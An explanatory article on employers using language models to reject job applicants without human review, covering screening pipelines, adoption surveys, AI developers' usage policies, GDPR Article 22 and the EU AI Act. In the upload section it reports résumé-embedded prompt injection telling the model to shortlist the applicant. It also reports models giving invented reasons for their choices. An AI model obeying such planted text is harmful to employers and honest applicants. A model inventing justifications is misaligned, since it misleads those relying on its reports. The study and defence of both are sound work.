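# Decisions by generative AI without human review: screening and rejecting job applicants

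## How a language model comes to reject a job applicant

Hiring usually begins with screening, when an employer removes most applications and keeps a shortlist. Recruiters used to do this by reading the applications. Software has long done part of the work, and an employer can now leave the judgement to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model compares a résumé with the job description and returns a verdict or a score. In some organisations a recruiter then reads the application and decides independently, while others send the rejection based on the model's output.

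A language model's rejection of a job applicant is a fully automated decision if it takes effect without a person first weighing that applicant's case. An employer can have a recruitment team, a written policy and a manager who signs off the shortlist, and still make fully automated decisions about everyone whose application nobody opened.

### From upload to rejection email

An applicant might apply for a job as a backend software engineer, one of 14 roles on which Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four language models in *Can AI Judge You?*. The job requires backend experience and skills in REST APIs (a common way for programs to exchange data over the web), SQL (the standard language for querying databases) and automated testing. The applicant uploads a résumé to the employer's applicant tracking system, the software recruiters use to store applications and move them from stage to stage.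 The system extracts the text from the file, and the model does not receive anything lost in the extraction.

Next, the software assembles a prompt, the text the model will receive, from the job description, the employer's screening rules, the résumé, and an instruction about the format of the answer. Because the rules and the résumé arrive in the same text, an applicant can plant a sentence in the résumé that tells the model to shortlist them. In tests by Roy and colleagues, such requests succeeded up to about 96% of the time, but less than 6% once the prompt clearly separated the applicant's words from the employer's instructions.

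The model then returns its answer, which may be "shortlist" or "reject", a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, or a rubric that marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear. The employer can also have the model compare two applicants or rank several. A "reject" is already a decision, but a score or ranking becomes one only when somebody sets a cut-off below which applications go no further.

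These settings alone can determine whether an applicant is rejected. MiniMax-M3, one of the tested models, gave the engineer's résumé an average score of 72.0 out of 100 when it contained everything the job required, and 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed. An employer with a cut-off of 60 would reject the weaker version. An employer that asked the same model to answer only "shortlist" or "reject" would not, because the model shortlisted both versions every time.

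A cut-off also doesn't carry over from one model to another. Roy and colleagues found that the score that best matched each model's own shortlist-or-reject answers was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer that switches models but keeps the same cut-off may unintentionally change which people it rejects. The whole configured screener (model, prompt, form of answer, cut-off and surrounding software) therefore needs to be evaluated, because the model's general reputation is rather weak evidence of how the screener will perform.

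Last, the tracking system marks the application as unsuccessful and sends a standard email.

### Where the person drops out

How much say a person has in the result depends on what the employer does with the model's answer before emailing the applicant, not on the form of the answer. An employer can hold a bare "reject" until a recruiter approves it, or feed a detailed rubric straight into an automatic rule.

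In the simplest case, the software compares an applicant's score with a cutoff and automatically sends a rejection if the score is lower. There is little doubt that no person took part in the decision.

Automated rejection is less obvious when the screener produces a ranked list. The recruiter opens a list sorted by score and reads from the top until there are enough people to interview. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2,404 applications per position in records from pymetrics, a vendor of screening software. If a recruiter with that many applications reads only the first 100, a person chooses the interviewees, but the other 2,304 applicants are rejected because of their position on the list, and no one considers whether that position is right. Those 2,304 rejections are fully automated decisions.

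How far down a ranked list recruiters read depends on its length. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier work with fewer applications, in which applicants from the bottom half of a ranking still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time. A ranking works as an aid only if recruiters read that far, and nobody has time to do that with thousands of applications.

Then there is approval in bulk. The screener marks 400 applications for rejection, and the recruiter selects them all and clicks "confirm". The log will show a human name against every one of those rejections. Yet a recruiter who opened none of the files had no way of spotting a mistake in any of them, and the click added a delay and nothing more. (Opening each file helps, though less than one might hope, because reviewers tend to follow the machine's recommendation.)

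Employers seem bad at telling which of these situations they are in. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The key finding of its resulting report, *Recruitment rewired*, was that many employers with automated recruitment are likely relying on "solely automated" decisions, roughly the legal term for decisions without human review. Most of them had believed their tools only supported decisions. *When the computer says no*, a commentary on the report by the law firm Blake Morgan, places the problem mainly in shortlisting. *Algorithms in the hiring room*, a commentary by the law firm Browne Jacobson, gives the examples of a recruiter who "validates" an algorithm's ranking and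 one who never opens an applicant's video before the rejection goes out.

Thirty employers are too few to estimate a national rate, and the regulator itself said only "likely". Still, the finding is a reason to distrust what any employer says, in a survey or elsewhere, about whether a human is in charge.

### Keyword filters, trained classifiers and language models

People use "AI screening" for tools that have little in common technically. The oldest are keyword and rule filters. The employer lists a credential, a minimum number of years or certain words, and the system drops or demotes applications that lack them. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a report from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, found that almost half of the companies it covered filtered out résumés with a gap in employment of more than six months. The filter cannot take the cause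 into account, whether it was a difficult pregnancy, an illness or a military spouse's move to a new posting. Such rules are crude, but anyone can read them and predict what they will do.

A trained classifier learns its standard from examples. At pymetrics, applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and appetite for risk. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". The employer shaped the result mainly by choosing which employees served as examples. Bommasani and colleagues did not test how well gameplay predicts job performance.

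A general-purpose language model needs no such training. An employer can write the job description into the prompt and use the model "out of the box", as *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts it. This is quick and cheap, and it can find qualified applicants whom a keyword filter would miss. For example, a veteran may have the skills for a job without the civilian credential that a filter looks for, and a language model can in principle recognise the match from a description of the work. However, a model that interprets freely can end up waiving a requirement instead of recognising that an applicant meets it. The employer also no longer has to show the system what a good employee in this job looks like, so nothing forces anyone to check the model's standard against the job before the first rejection goes out.

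A filter can report only a failed rule, and a classifier reports a number, but a language model can also write a fluent justification for any verdict, and that justification may be false. When Castleman and colleagues gave models pairs of equally qualified applicants, some outputs described the applicants as equally qualified and then justified a choice by "better formatting", although the two résumés looked alike.

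The output can also depend on wording and layout. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. The team ran every résumé 20 times, using the setting meant to minimise randomness, to allow for differences between responses to identical requests. The evidence on prompt phrasing is mixed. Earlier research found language models sensitive to it, but Castleman and colleagues got similar results with three versions of their prompts, so an employer would have to test its own prompts.

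### How common it is

Some adoption figures measure how many employers use any algorithm to screen applicants, some measure how many use a language model, and some measure how many reject applicants whom nobody has reviewed. Writers often cite one kind of figure as if it were another.

The best-known figure is that 90% of US employers screen with algorithms. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives it as the share that "use AI screening tools". The article summarises the study by Bommasani and colleagues, who write "over 90%" and cite *Hidden Workers*. Castleman and colleagues write that roughly 90% of employers "allegedly" rely on such tools, and cite the New York Times and the World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025). The World Economic Forum article states that "more than 90%" of employers "filter or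 rank" applications automatically, which is nearly the same wording as in *Hidden Workers*.

In January and February 2020, Fuller and colleagues surveyed 2,275 senior leaders at organisations with 50 or more staff, 760 of them in the United States and the rest in Britain and Germany. Of all these employers, 63% had a recruitment management system (75% in the United States). The famous figure is the share that used their system to filter or rank applicants at the outset, which was 94% for middle-skill jobs and 92% for high-skill ones. This must be a share of the employers that had a system, since the others had none to filter with. It comes to about 59% of the whole sample, and about 70% of the American employers if American users answered like the others. The survey left out small firms. It also took place almost three years before the release of ChatGPT, so it provides no evidence about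 the language models that employers use today.

(The World Economic Forum article adds that 88% of companies use AI for initial screening. *Hidden Workers* contains an 88% too, but there it is the share of employers who agreed that their process screens out qualified high-skill candidates. Whether the one grew out of the other is anybody's guess.)

Newer surveys give lower figures for screening itself. SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, surveyed more than 1,900 of them for its 2026 research (House, 2026, *The Real Impact of AI in HR*). According to SHRM's *AI in HR 2026* (2026), 27% of organisations use AI in recruiting, which includes writing job advertisements and scheduling interviews. In SHRM's 2025 survey, as reported second-hand by the vendor Stealth Agents, 44% of the organisations that used AI for recruiting used it to screen résumés. If that share still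 held in 2026, about 12% of organisations screened résumés with AI. The share of *applicants* who meet such a screener must be higher, probably much higher, because 60% of organisations with 5,000 or more employees have adopted AI, and those attract the most applications.

Resume Genius, which sells résumé-writing tools, polled 1,000 US hiring managers for its 2026 report. Of these, 79% said that their company uses AI somewhere in hiring, and 35% named screening or ranking as a use, according to Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI During the Recruitment*. MyPerfectResume, which also sells résumé-writing tools, asked about rejection in its 2026 survey. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*, 73% of employers said that they use AI in hiring decisions, 65% of hiring managers said that AI rejects applicants before any human review,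 and 14% said that it rejects more than half of all applicants.

The 65% is very likely a share of employers that use AI, which would make it about 47% of all employers. HRD's *Hiring managers deploy AI to filter surging applications* describes the same survey and reports that half of the employers *using AI* said that it automatically rejects up to 50% of applications. Adding the 14% brings the total to 64%. Even 47% is hard to reconcile with the Resume Genius survey, which put AI screening of any kind at 35%. The samples differ, hiring managers may not know what the software does, and both sponsors earn money from applicants who worry about getting past a machine. Surveys may also undercount, since the British employers who mistook automated decisions for decision support would have answered "no" in good faith. More than a handful of employers clearly reject applicants without review, but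 nobody has a trustworthy rate.

The evidence is weaker for language models in particular, because all of these surveys count "AI" as a whole. Business secrecy makes reliable statistics unavailable, so Castleman and colleagues can only hypothesize that many smaller companies and government agencies use general-purpose models unmodified. They also mention anecdotes of recruiters who do so without their employer's approval.

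### Why employers do it

Employers let language models reject applicants mainly because they receive so many applications. Goldman Sachs received 315,126 applications for its 2024 internships, according to the World Economic Forum article, and Google received more than 3 million applications that year. Ordinary vacancies have the same problem on a smaller scale. A recruiter who spent two minutes on each of 2,404 applications for one position would need 80 hours to read them.

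Applicants' own AI tools further increase the number of applications. Stanford HAI reports that companies now receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022, and attributes this to a weak job market and to AI that makes applying almost effortless. *AI in action*, by the recruitment firm Robert Walters, describes the resulting loop, in which employers filter with AI, candidates respond with generated CVs and bots that apply in bulk, and employers then have more reason to filter. Polished generated text also makes résumés harder to tell apart, so recruiters learn less from a quick skim than they used to.

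More applications cost more to screen. The World Economic Forum article claims a saving of 87.64% in one hiring scenario. The figure concerns an AI interviewer from the company micro1, which the article promotes, and it seems too precise for a single scenario. A large saving is still plausible, because most of it comes from early-stage work that recruiters no longer do. An employer that had someone properly read every application before rejecting it would lose much of that saving.

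## Why a decision that no person reviews is treated as sensitive

An employer that stops reading applications saves money, but most of the harm from its mistakes falls on applicants. Many governments want a person involved to protect them. According to *The right to human decision* (2026), the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have all endorsed some right to have important AI decisions reviewed by a person with the final say. Six reasons for concern come up repeatedly. Some are stronger than others, and some would apply just as much to a human recruiter.

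### The reasons, and how well they hold

The size of the loss is the obvious place to start. A job is most people's income, and a rejection at screening ends the matter before anyone has met the applicant. But most applicants for a popular job lose out whoever does the screening. If an employer interviews 20 people out of 2,404, the other 2,384 get nothing, however carefully someone reads their applications. The stakes are a reason to screen well, and they don't show that a person has to do it. (They do grow if many employers' screeners reject the same people.)

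False rejections are also hard to notice. An employer that hires the wrong person usually finds out within months, but one that rejects the right person never does, because that person goes to work somewhere else. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who missed out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. A recruiter who rejects a good résumé doesn't find out either, but one who has opened the file might notice that the software garbled half of the text. With automatic rejection, nobody can notice this. This seems the best of the six reasons for treating unreviewed decisions as sensitive.

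The harm grows when one fault repeats across thousands of cases. Ten recruiters who each misjudge 5% of applicants will make partly different mistakes, so someone whom one recruiter undervalues may do fine with another. A screener that misjudges 5% of 2,404 applicants gets about 120 people wrong, and they probably have something in common, such as a two-column résumé that the software can't extract or a foreign degree that the model scores too low. Applying again won't help them. A single correction to the prompt can fix every later decision, which a training day for recruiters can't do, but somebody has to find the fault first, and the employer doesn't see which rejections were mistaken.

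The complaint that nobody can give the applicant reasons is weaker than it sounds, because people often decide without giving reasons too. *A Right to a Better Decision*, by the law professor Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, quotes Huq, who mentions police stops in the street and the US Supreme Court's refusals to hear a case. Employers were also sending standard rejection emails long before language models. The applicant mainly loses the possibility of questioning someone later, if the dispute gets that far. A court can ask a recruiter who read the application what she was thinking, while a language model can also produce an answer, but it may be invented.

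It can also be unclear who is responsible when the screener rejects a qualified applicant. The vendor may choose the model and write the standard prompt, the employer adds its rules and sets the cut-off, and another company trained the model, so each can blame the others. The same can happen with a recruitment agency, and a contract can settle who pays. Adding a human reviewer makes that person responsible on paper, but then a recruiter who only approved rejections in bulk takes the blame, while the people who wrote the prompt do not. It would be better to agree in advance on who must test the screener.

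Last, the system judges people without hearing them. The legal scholar Danielle Citron made this argument about government systems, well before anyone screened résumés with a language model. In American law, due process is the fair procedure that the state owes a person before it takes something away. An agency that decides one person's case owes that person notice and often a hearing, and an agency that makes a general rule has to let the public take part. An automated system does both, because it decides each case by a rule that programmers have put into code, and Citron objects that it provides neither set of safeguards. A hearing afterwards helps less than it should, because the person has had no meaningful notice of what the system did and the hearing officer tends to presume that the computer is right. The usual cost-benefit test for how much procedure is due also works poorly here,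 because deciphering a system's logic has a high fixed cost, while the benefit of correcting it accumulates over many inaccurate decisions.

The part about rules also applies to hiring. "Reject anyone with less than five years' experience" is a general rule that may affect thousands of people, and one person in the HR department can put it into a prompt in a minute, with no debate and no notice to the applicants. The part about hearings doesn't apply, because a private employer doesn't owe applicants constitutional due process, and applicants never got a hearing at the screening stage.

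### Why it takes two conditions

A decision is much more worrying when it has both little oversight and a material effect than when it has only one of them. The expected harm from a system is roughly N × e × u × c, where N is the number of decisions, e the share that are wrong, u the share of wrong decisions that nobody catches in time, and c the harm each of these does to the person concerned. Little oversight pushes u towards 1, and a material effect means a large c. If either u or c is close to zero, so is the expected harm. Software that books interview slots without supervision will sometimes pick a bad time, but the applicant can ask for another. A model's suggestion about whom to promote matters a great deal, but a manager who knows the staff can overrule it.

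Some uses of generative AI in hiring are more sensitive than others. If a model drafts a job advert and a recruiter edits it before publication, a needless degree requirement could still put off good applicants. But the advert doesn't decide whether any particular applicant is rejected, and anyone can read it and object. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* exempts business operations of this kind, which neither advise nor decide about a specific individual, from its rules on high-risk uses.

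A reading queue sorted by a model is harder to classify. If a recruiter reads all 60 applications in it, the order probably makes some difference, because people tire and the first few applications set expectations, but a person still reads every one. If the recruiter stops partway down a longer queue, the remaining applications are rejected because of where the model ranked them, and no person has read them. The software and settings may be identical in both cases, and an employer can move from the first to the second just because a vacancy was popular. An automatic rejection email meets both conditions from the start.

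Some companies' rules apply even when a person reviews the decision. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes an internal framework that counts a use as "sensitive" if it might directly lead to the denial of consequential services, with employment among the examples. The definition makes no exception for supervised systems. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid some uses even with human review, including inferring people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and classifying people by their "personal traits". A screener that rated applicants' personalities from their cover letters would seem to break the rule on personal traits even if a person checked the ratings.

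### What the developers require

All four large American developers compared here forbid, in some form, fully automated rejection of job applicants. Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), and OpenAI's on 20 November 2026. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from December 2024, and version 2.0 of Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct dates from April 2025.

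| Developer | Areas named | Human involvement | Business customers | Main change in wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Twelve, including employment, education, housing, credit, insurance, medical and migration | "Human review" | Yes, under one set of rules for all products | "High-stakes decisions" became "high-stakes actions" in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Eleven, including employment, credit, insurance, housing, education, public benefits and legal status | Meaningful review by a qualified person who can change the result | Yes, including those that reach the model through a cloud provider or reseller | The 2026 text dropped a limit to consumer-facing uses |
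| Google | Seven examples: employment, healthcare, finance, legal, housing, insurance and social welfare | "Human supervision" | Yes, if they use a product or service that refers to the policy | The 2024 text added the condition about human supervision |
| Microsoft | Effects instead of sectors, such as those on employment opportunities, finances, legal position or human rights | "Appropriate human oversight" | Yes, the code is for them | The rule on making decisions now also covers taking actions |

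The wording on human involvement matters most. An employer could say that it "supervises" a screener if a manager looks at a monthly dashboard, and it might even be able to call a bulk click "review", since OpenAI doesn't define the word. Anthropic is much stricter. It requires a person with the training or experience to evaluate the output to review each recommendation before the employer acts on it. That person must have the authority to change the recommendation and remains responsible for the result. The requirement covers "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates", so it applies to a sorted queue as well. Anthropic waives the review for some decisions that are wholly favourable to the person, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for any hiring decision. That makes sense, because moving one applicant up a shortlist usually moves another down.

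Anthropic also requires customers to tell the applicant that AI helped produce the decision. Microsoft has a similar rule against letting people believe that a person made a decision when an AI made it. A rejection email signed "The recruitment team", with no mention of AI anywhere, would break Anthropic's rule and arguably Microsoft's.

An important change for employers in Anthropic's new policy is that the high-risk rules now apply to anyone who uses its products to make a high-risk recommendation. An earlier version required a qualified professional to review content that a business provided to its consumers. In its 2025 update, Anthropic explained that the requirements were for consumer-facing outputs, "not for business to business interactions". A vendor that sold scores to employers could therefore argue that it was exempt.

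The rules don't apply where the customer uses the model to apply a fixed rule and the model exercises no judgement about the individual. It isn't always clear whether a use meets this exemption. Suppose an employer has a model extract each applicant's years of experience, and ordinary code then rejects everyone with fewer than five. The cut-off is a fixed rule, but the model has to decide whether two years of part-time freelance work count, so the employer would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

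In November 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* referred to "decisions". The newer text refers to "actions", including decisions, transactions and submissions that materially affect a person. The change seems aimed at software agents, which can both choose whom to reject and send the rejection email. Microsoft had made a similar change by April 2025. The older rule in its *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* mentioned only making decisions.

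The previous version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* listed automated decisions under content intended to misinform, next to impersonation. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers one family of models, still does, and it makes no exception for decisions that a person supervises. That rule could be read as banning every automated decision about employment or only the deceptive ones. The 2024 version of the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* moved the rule to the section on dangerous and illegal activities and limited it to decisions with a "material detrimental impact" on individual rights. Google can make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms, and OpenAI can approve exceptions for specific partners.

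An employer that buys the model through a cloud service must still follow these rules. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) records that since June 2026 the company's code of conduct has also covered other companies' models on Azure, its cloud platform. An employer that used Anthropic's model there would have to follow both companies' rules, which in practice means following Anthropic's.

### Whether anyone enforces them

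Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could each in principle stop serving a customer that breaks their rules. Anthropic may also warn or throttle the customer, OpenAI lets the customer appeal, and Microsoft decides at its sole discretion. A help page on Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says that Google detects violations with a combination of automated systems and human reviewers. The other three companies also do their own monitoring.

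None of these documents gives an example of a company losing access because it rejected applicants without review. Anthropic's September threat intelligence report (Anthropic, 2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted over eight months. It covers seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud and surveillance, but not automated decisions about people. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic doesn't enforce the rule, because the report is about malicious actors and would be unlikely to cover a careless HR department.

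A more basic reason to expect little enforcement is that the model's developer can't see whether a person reviews the decision. It can see the request to score a résumé and the resulting score, but a recruiter would open the file in the employer's own tracking system. An employer that reviews every rejection may therefore send exactly the same requests as one that reviews none. OpenAI used to require outside developers to register the applications they built, which gave it a chance to ask about review, but it ended that requirement in November 2022 and has relied on monitoring since.

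The policies are still somewhat useful to buyers, who can ask a vendor which model it uses and how the product meets that developer's rules. A vendor that can't answer is probably not meeting them. The policies do little for the applicant, who isn't a party to the agreement. Even if a complaint led the developer to cut off the employer's access, that wouldn't get the applicant an interview.

### The case against requiring a person

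Two human recruiters can disagree about the same résumé, and the same recruiter can judge it differently at different times. Field experiments have repeatedly found that recruiters also discriminate. It is therefore unfair to compare an AI screener with an ideal recruiter who has unlimited time.

Huq considers four grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the decision process, and wider effects on social power. He concludes that none of them justifies such a right in general. He argues that machines often make fewer errors overall than people do, and that court procedure can baffle a defendant about as much as an algorithm can. He proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court and which would take account of due process, privacy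 and equality.

He is most persuasive on dignity. A human judge may be a powerful stranger who ranks people in a hurry and perhaps dislikes them, so being judged by a person may be less respectful than many people assume. Some would prefer the machine. Coglianese agrees, and points to eBay, where customers who have used the automated dispute tool are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. The comparison is a bit generous to screeners, since a job applicant has no say in the choice of tool and gets no resolution from it.

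Insisting that people make the decisions can also make results worse. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents. The people who then made the choices found far fewer bad pipes. In an essay in Psyche, he also claims that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes.

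Human review can make decisions worse overall if reviewers overturn good decisions as well as bad ones. Suppose a screener gets 10% of applicants wrong and a reviewer catches half of those errors, which corrects 5% of all decisions. If she also overturns more than about 5.6% of the correct decisions, she adds more errors than she fixes. If she agrees with every decision, the employer has paid for her time and gained nothing. A rule that only requires "human review" allows all of these outcomes.

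In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the version of this right in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has failed to serve any of the purposes people have claimed for it, from accurate decisions to individual dignity. He wants the law to protect human agency by other means, because he thinks putting a person in the loop is no longer enough.

These arguments give little support to an employer that rejects applicants with an off-the-shelf language model. Huq was writing about decisions by the state and about machine learning, which he considers feasible where there are many similar decisions and enough historical data to predict from. He includes hiring, but he also thinks machines should not decide where there is nothing suitable to predict, such as in hiring for a job that has no good measure of performance. An employer that pastes a job description into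 a prompt has usually not shown the model how any past hire turned out, so it has no grounds for calling the score calibrated. Coglianese's point that bias in a machine can in principle be corrected mathematically also depends on someone measuring the bias first. Even on Huq's view, then, an employer that has never tested its screener should not let it reject anyone.

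## What European and British law requires

An employer that breaks a developer's usage policy risks losing access to the model. If the employer breaks data protection law, a regulator can fine it and the applicant can sue. The EU's main rule on fully automated decisions is Article 22 of the GDPR. Britain kept that rule when it left the EU and replaced it in February 2026.

Under both EU and British law, a lawyer would first ask whether there is a decision, whether it is solely automated, and whether it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the applicant. If all three are true, the lawyer would then ask whether the employer may make such a decision at all and, if so, what it owes the applicant. The two laws agree on most of these questions but differ sharply on whether the employer may make the decision.

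### Article 22 of the GDPR

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads Article 22 as a prohibition, although it is worded as a right not to be subject to such decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the court held that a breach can occur without anyone invoking the right. An employer therefore can't use the fact that no applicant objected as a defence.

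In hiring, it is usually easy to show that a decision was made and that its effect is serious enough. A rejection doesn't change the applicant's legal status, but losing the chance of a job is a "similarly significant" effect. The GDPR's recitals, the introductory text that courts use to interpret its articles, give "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example.

Most disputes are about the word "solely" in Article 22. The article doesn't apply if a recruiter weighs each case before the rejection goes out, so employers have a strong incentive to claim that a recruiter does. A nominal reviewer isn't enough. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes British and EU guidance under which reviewers must check the system's recommendation and must not "routinely" apply it.

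Where Article 22 does apply, the employer needs one of three exceptions. The first covers decisions necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. The 315,126 applications for Goldman Sachs internships might meet that description. An employer with 400 applications would find it hard to argue that it needs such software, because a recruiter who spent two minutes on each could read them all in two working days. The example covers only the removal of irrelevant applications, so even a very large employer can't rely on it to justify a model that ranks qualified applicants against each other.

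The second exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, with suitable safeguards. A private employer will rarely find a law that authorises it to reject applicants automatically.

The third is explicit consent. Consent under the GDPR has to be freely given, and someone who needs a job and has no other way to apply for it can't freely refuse. The employer could offer a human reading to everyone who declines, provided that declining doesn't hurt their chances. Recruiters would then have to read those applications, as well as those of anyone who later withdrew consent. *Algorithmic Bosses and Digital Colleagues*, a 2026 conference slide deck by the privacy lawyers Barnfield and Ruehr, lists explicit consent among the requirements for AI screening in Europe, with a question mark after it.

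An employer that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. It must also tell applicants beforehand that it makes automated decisions and give them meaningful information about their logic and likely consequences (in a later case, C-203/22, the court considered how much information is required). The chance to appeal to a recruiter after a rejection is a safeguard, but the original rejection was still solely automated and still needed an exception.

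Résumés often contain what the GDPR calls special categories of data, such as health, religion, ethnic origin and trade union membership. An applicant may explain a gap in employment by mentioning cancer treatment, or list voluntary work at a mosque. An employer may not base an automated decision on such data without explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law. A keyword filter that looks only for a qualification does not use the line about cancer, but a language model receives the whole text, and the employer would have trouble proving that the line did not affect the score. It would be safer to remove such details before the text reaches the model, although some will probably be missed.

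In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR so that a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. This would help the employer with 400 applications. The proposal is separate from the AI Omnibus that the EU adopted in July 2026, which amends the AI Act and two laws on aviation and machinery but does not change the GDPR. Barnfield and Ruehr's slides still list the GDPR changes only as "proposals", with a question mark. The existing Article 22 binds employers until an amendment takes effect, so anyone who wants to rely on the looser wording should first check that it has.

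### When a score is already the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed, and a court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the CJEU.

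The CJEU held that "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically, and the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Because the score played a determining role, producing it was itself a decision under Article 22. The CJEU was concerned that if only the bank made a decision, there would be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank would have to explain a score it didn't understand.

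The ruling does not make every score a decision. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. It gave no percentage, and a score that lenders treated as one factor among several might well fall outside Article 22.

The same reasoning can apply to a language model's score. Suppose a model scores 600 applicants below 60 and recruiters advance only 6 of them. A low score then leads to rejection 99% of the time, which closely resembles the banks' behaviour in SCHUFA. The fact that recruiters also reject many high scorers doesn't help the employer, because the SCHUFA finding concerned what happened after a low score. If recruiters advanced 120 of the 600, the employer could better argue that the score didn't determine the result.

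A high rate of agreement isn't conclusive, however. Recruiters who carefully read all 600 applications might also reject 99% of them if the screener is good and those applicants plainly lack the required skills. To show that its recruiters make the decisions, an employer would need records of which files they opened, what they considered and how often they disagreed with the model.

Under the judgment, a vendor that keeps its own profiles of people and sells scores to many employers would need its own exception under Article 22, because it is in much the same position as SCHUFA. Many vendors only process applications on an employer's instructions. The employer is then the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Browne Jacobson warn British employers that the controller remains responsible for compliance whatever technology it buys.

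### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems much as older laws regulate products. Annex III lists recruitment as a high-risk use, in particular analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Barnfield and Ruehr think some screening tools arguably qualify, but advise employers to start by assuming that the risk is high. A system that profiles people never qualifies. Under the GDPR's definition, profiling includes predicting someone's performance at work, so scoring how well an applicant suits a job almost certainly counts.

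Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override a result and stop the system. For recruitment, the article doesn't require a person to review every rejection. An employer could therefore use a screener that satisfies Article 14 to make fully automated decisions, which Article 22 of the GDPR would restrict.

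Article 26 sets out the duties of the "deployer", here the employer. The employer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, even when a recruiter, not the system, makes the decision.

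An employer that builds its own screener from a general-purpose model may have many more duties. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The company would then need a risk management system, technical documentation, a conformity assessment and an entry in the EU's register. A small company could plausibly become a provider, probably without knowing it, by pasting job descriptions into a chatbot and rejecting people based on the answers.

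None of these recruitment duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, citing delays to technical standards and national authorities. The new date covers the parts of the Act that contain Articles 14, 25 and 26, for the uses listed in Annex III. The Omnibus leaves the requirements of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but amends Article 25 so that the original provider must give a new provider documentation and access for testing, unless the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one.

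Some screeners will be exempt for longer, because the Act won't apply to a system that was on the market before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly after that date. The relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale, so a vendor that launched a screener in November 2027 could still sell it to new customers in 2029 without having to comply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Vendors of language-model screeners will probably want to replace the underlying model before long. Whether this counts as a significant change is debatable, but it should, since a new model can reject different people at the same cut-off.

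The Omnibus also makes it easier to look for discrimination. It gives employers that use high-risk systems a legal basis for processing special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously only providers of those systems had this basis.

### How Britain relaxed the rule

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. The ICO describes the reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*). For ordinary personal data, an automated rejection no longer has to fall within the exceptions for contract, legal authorisation or consent. The employer still needs a lawful basis for using the data, but that can be its legitimate interest in filling the job.

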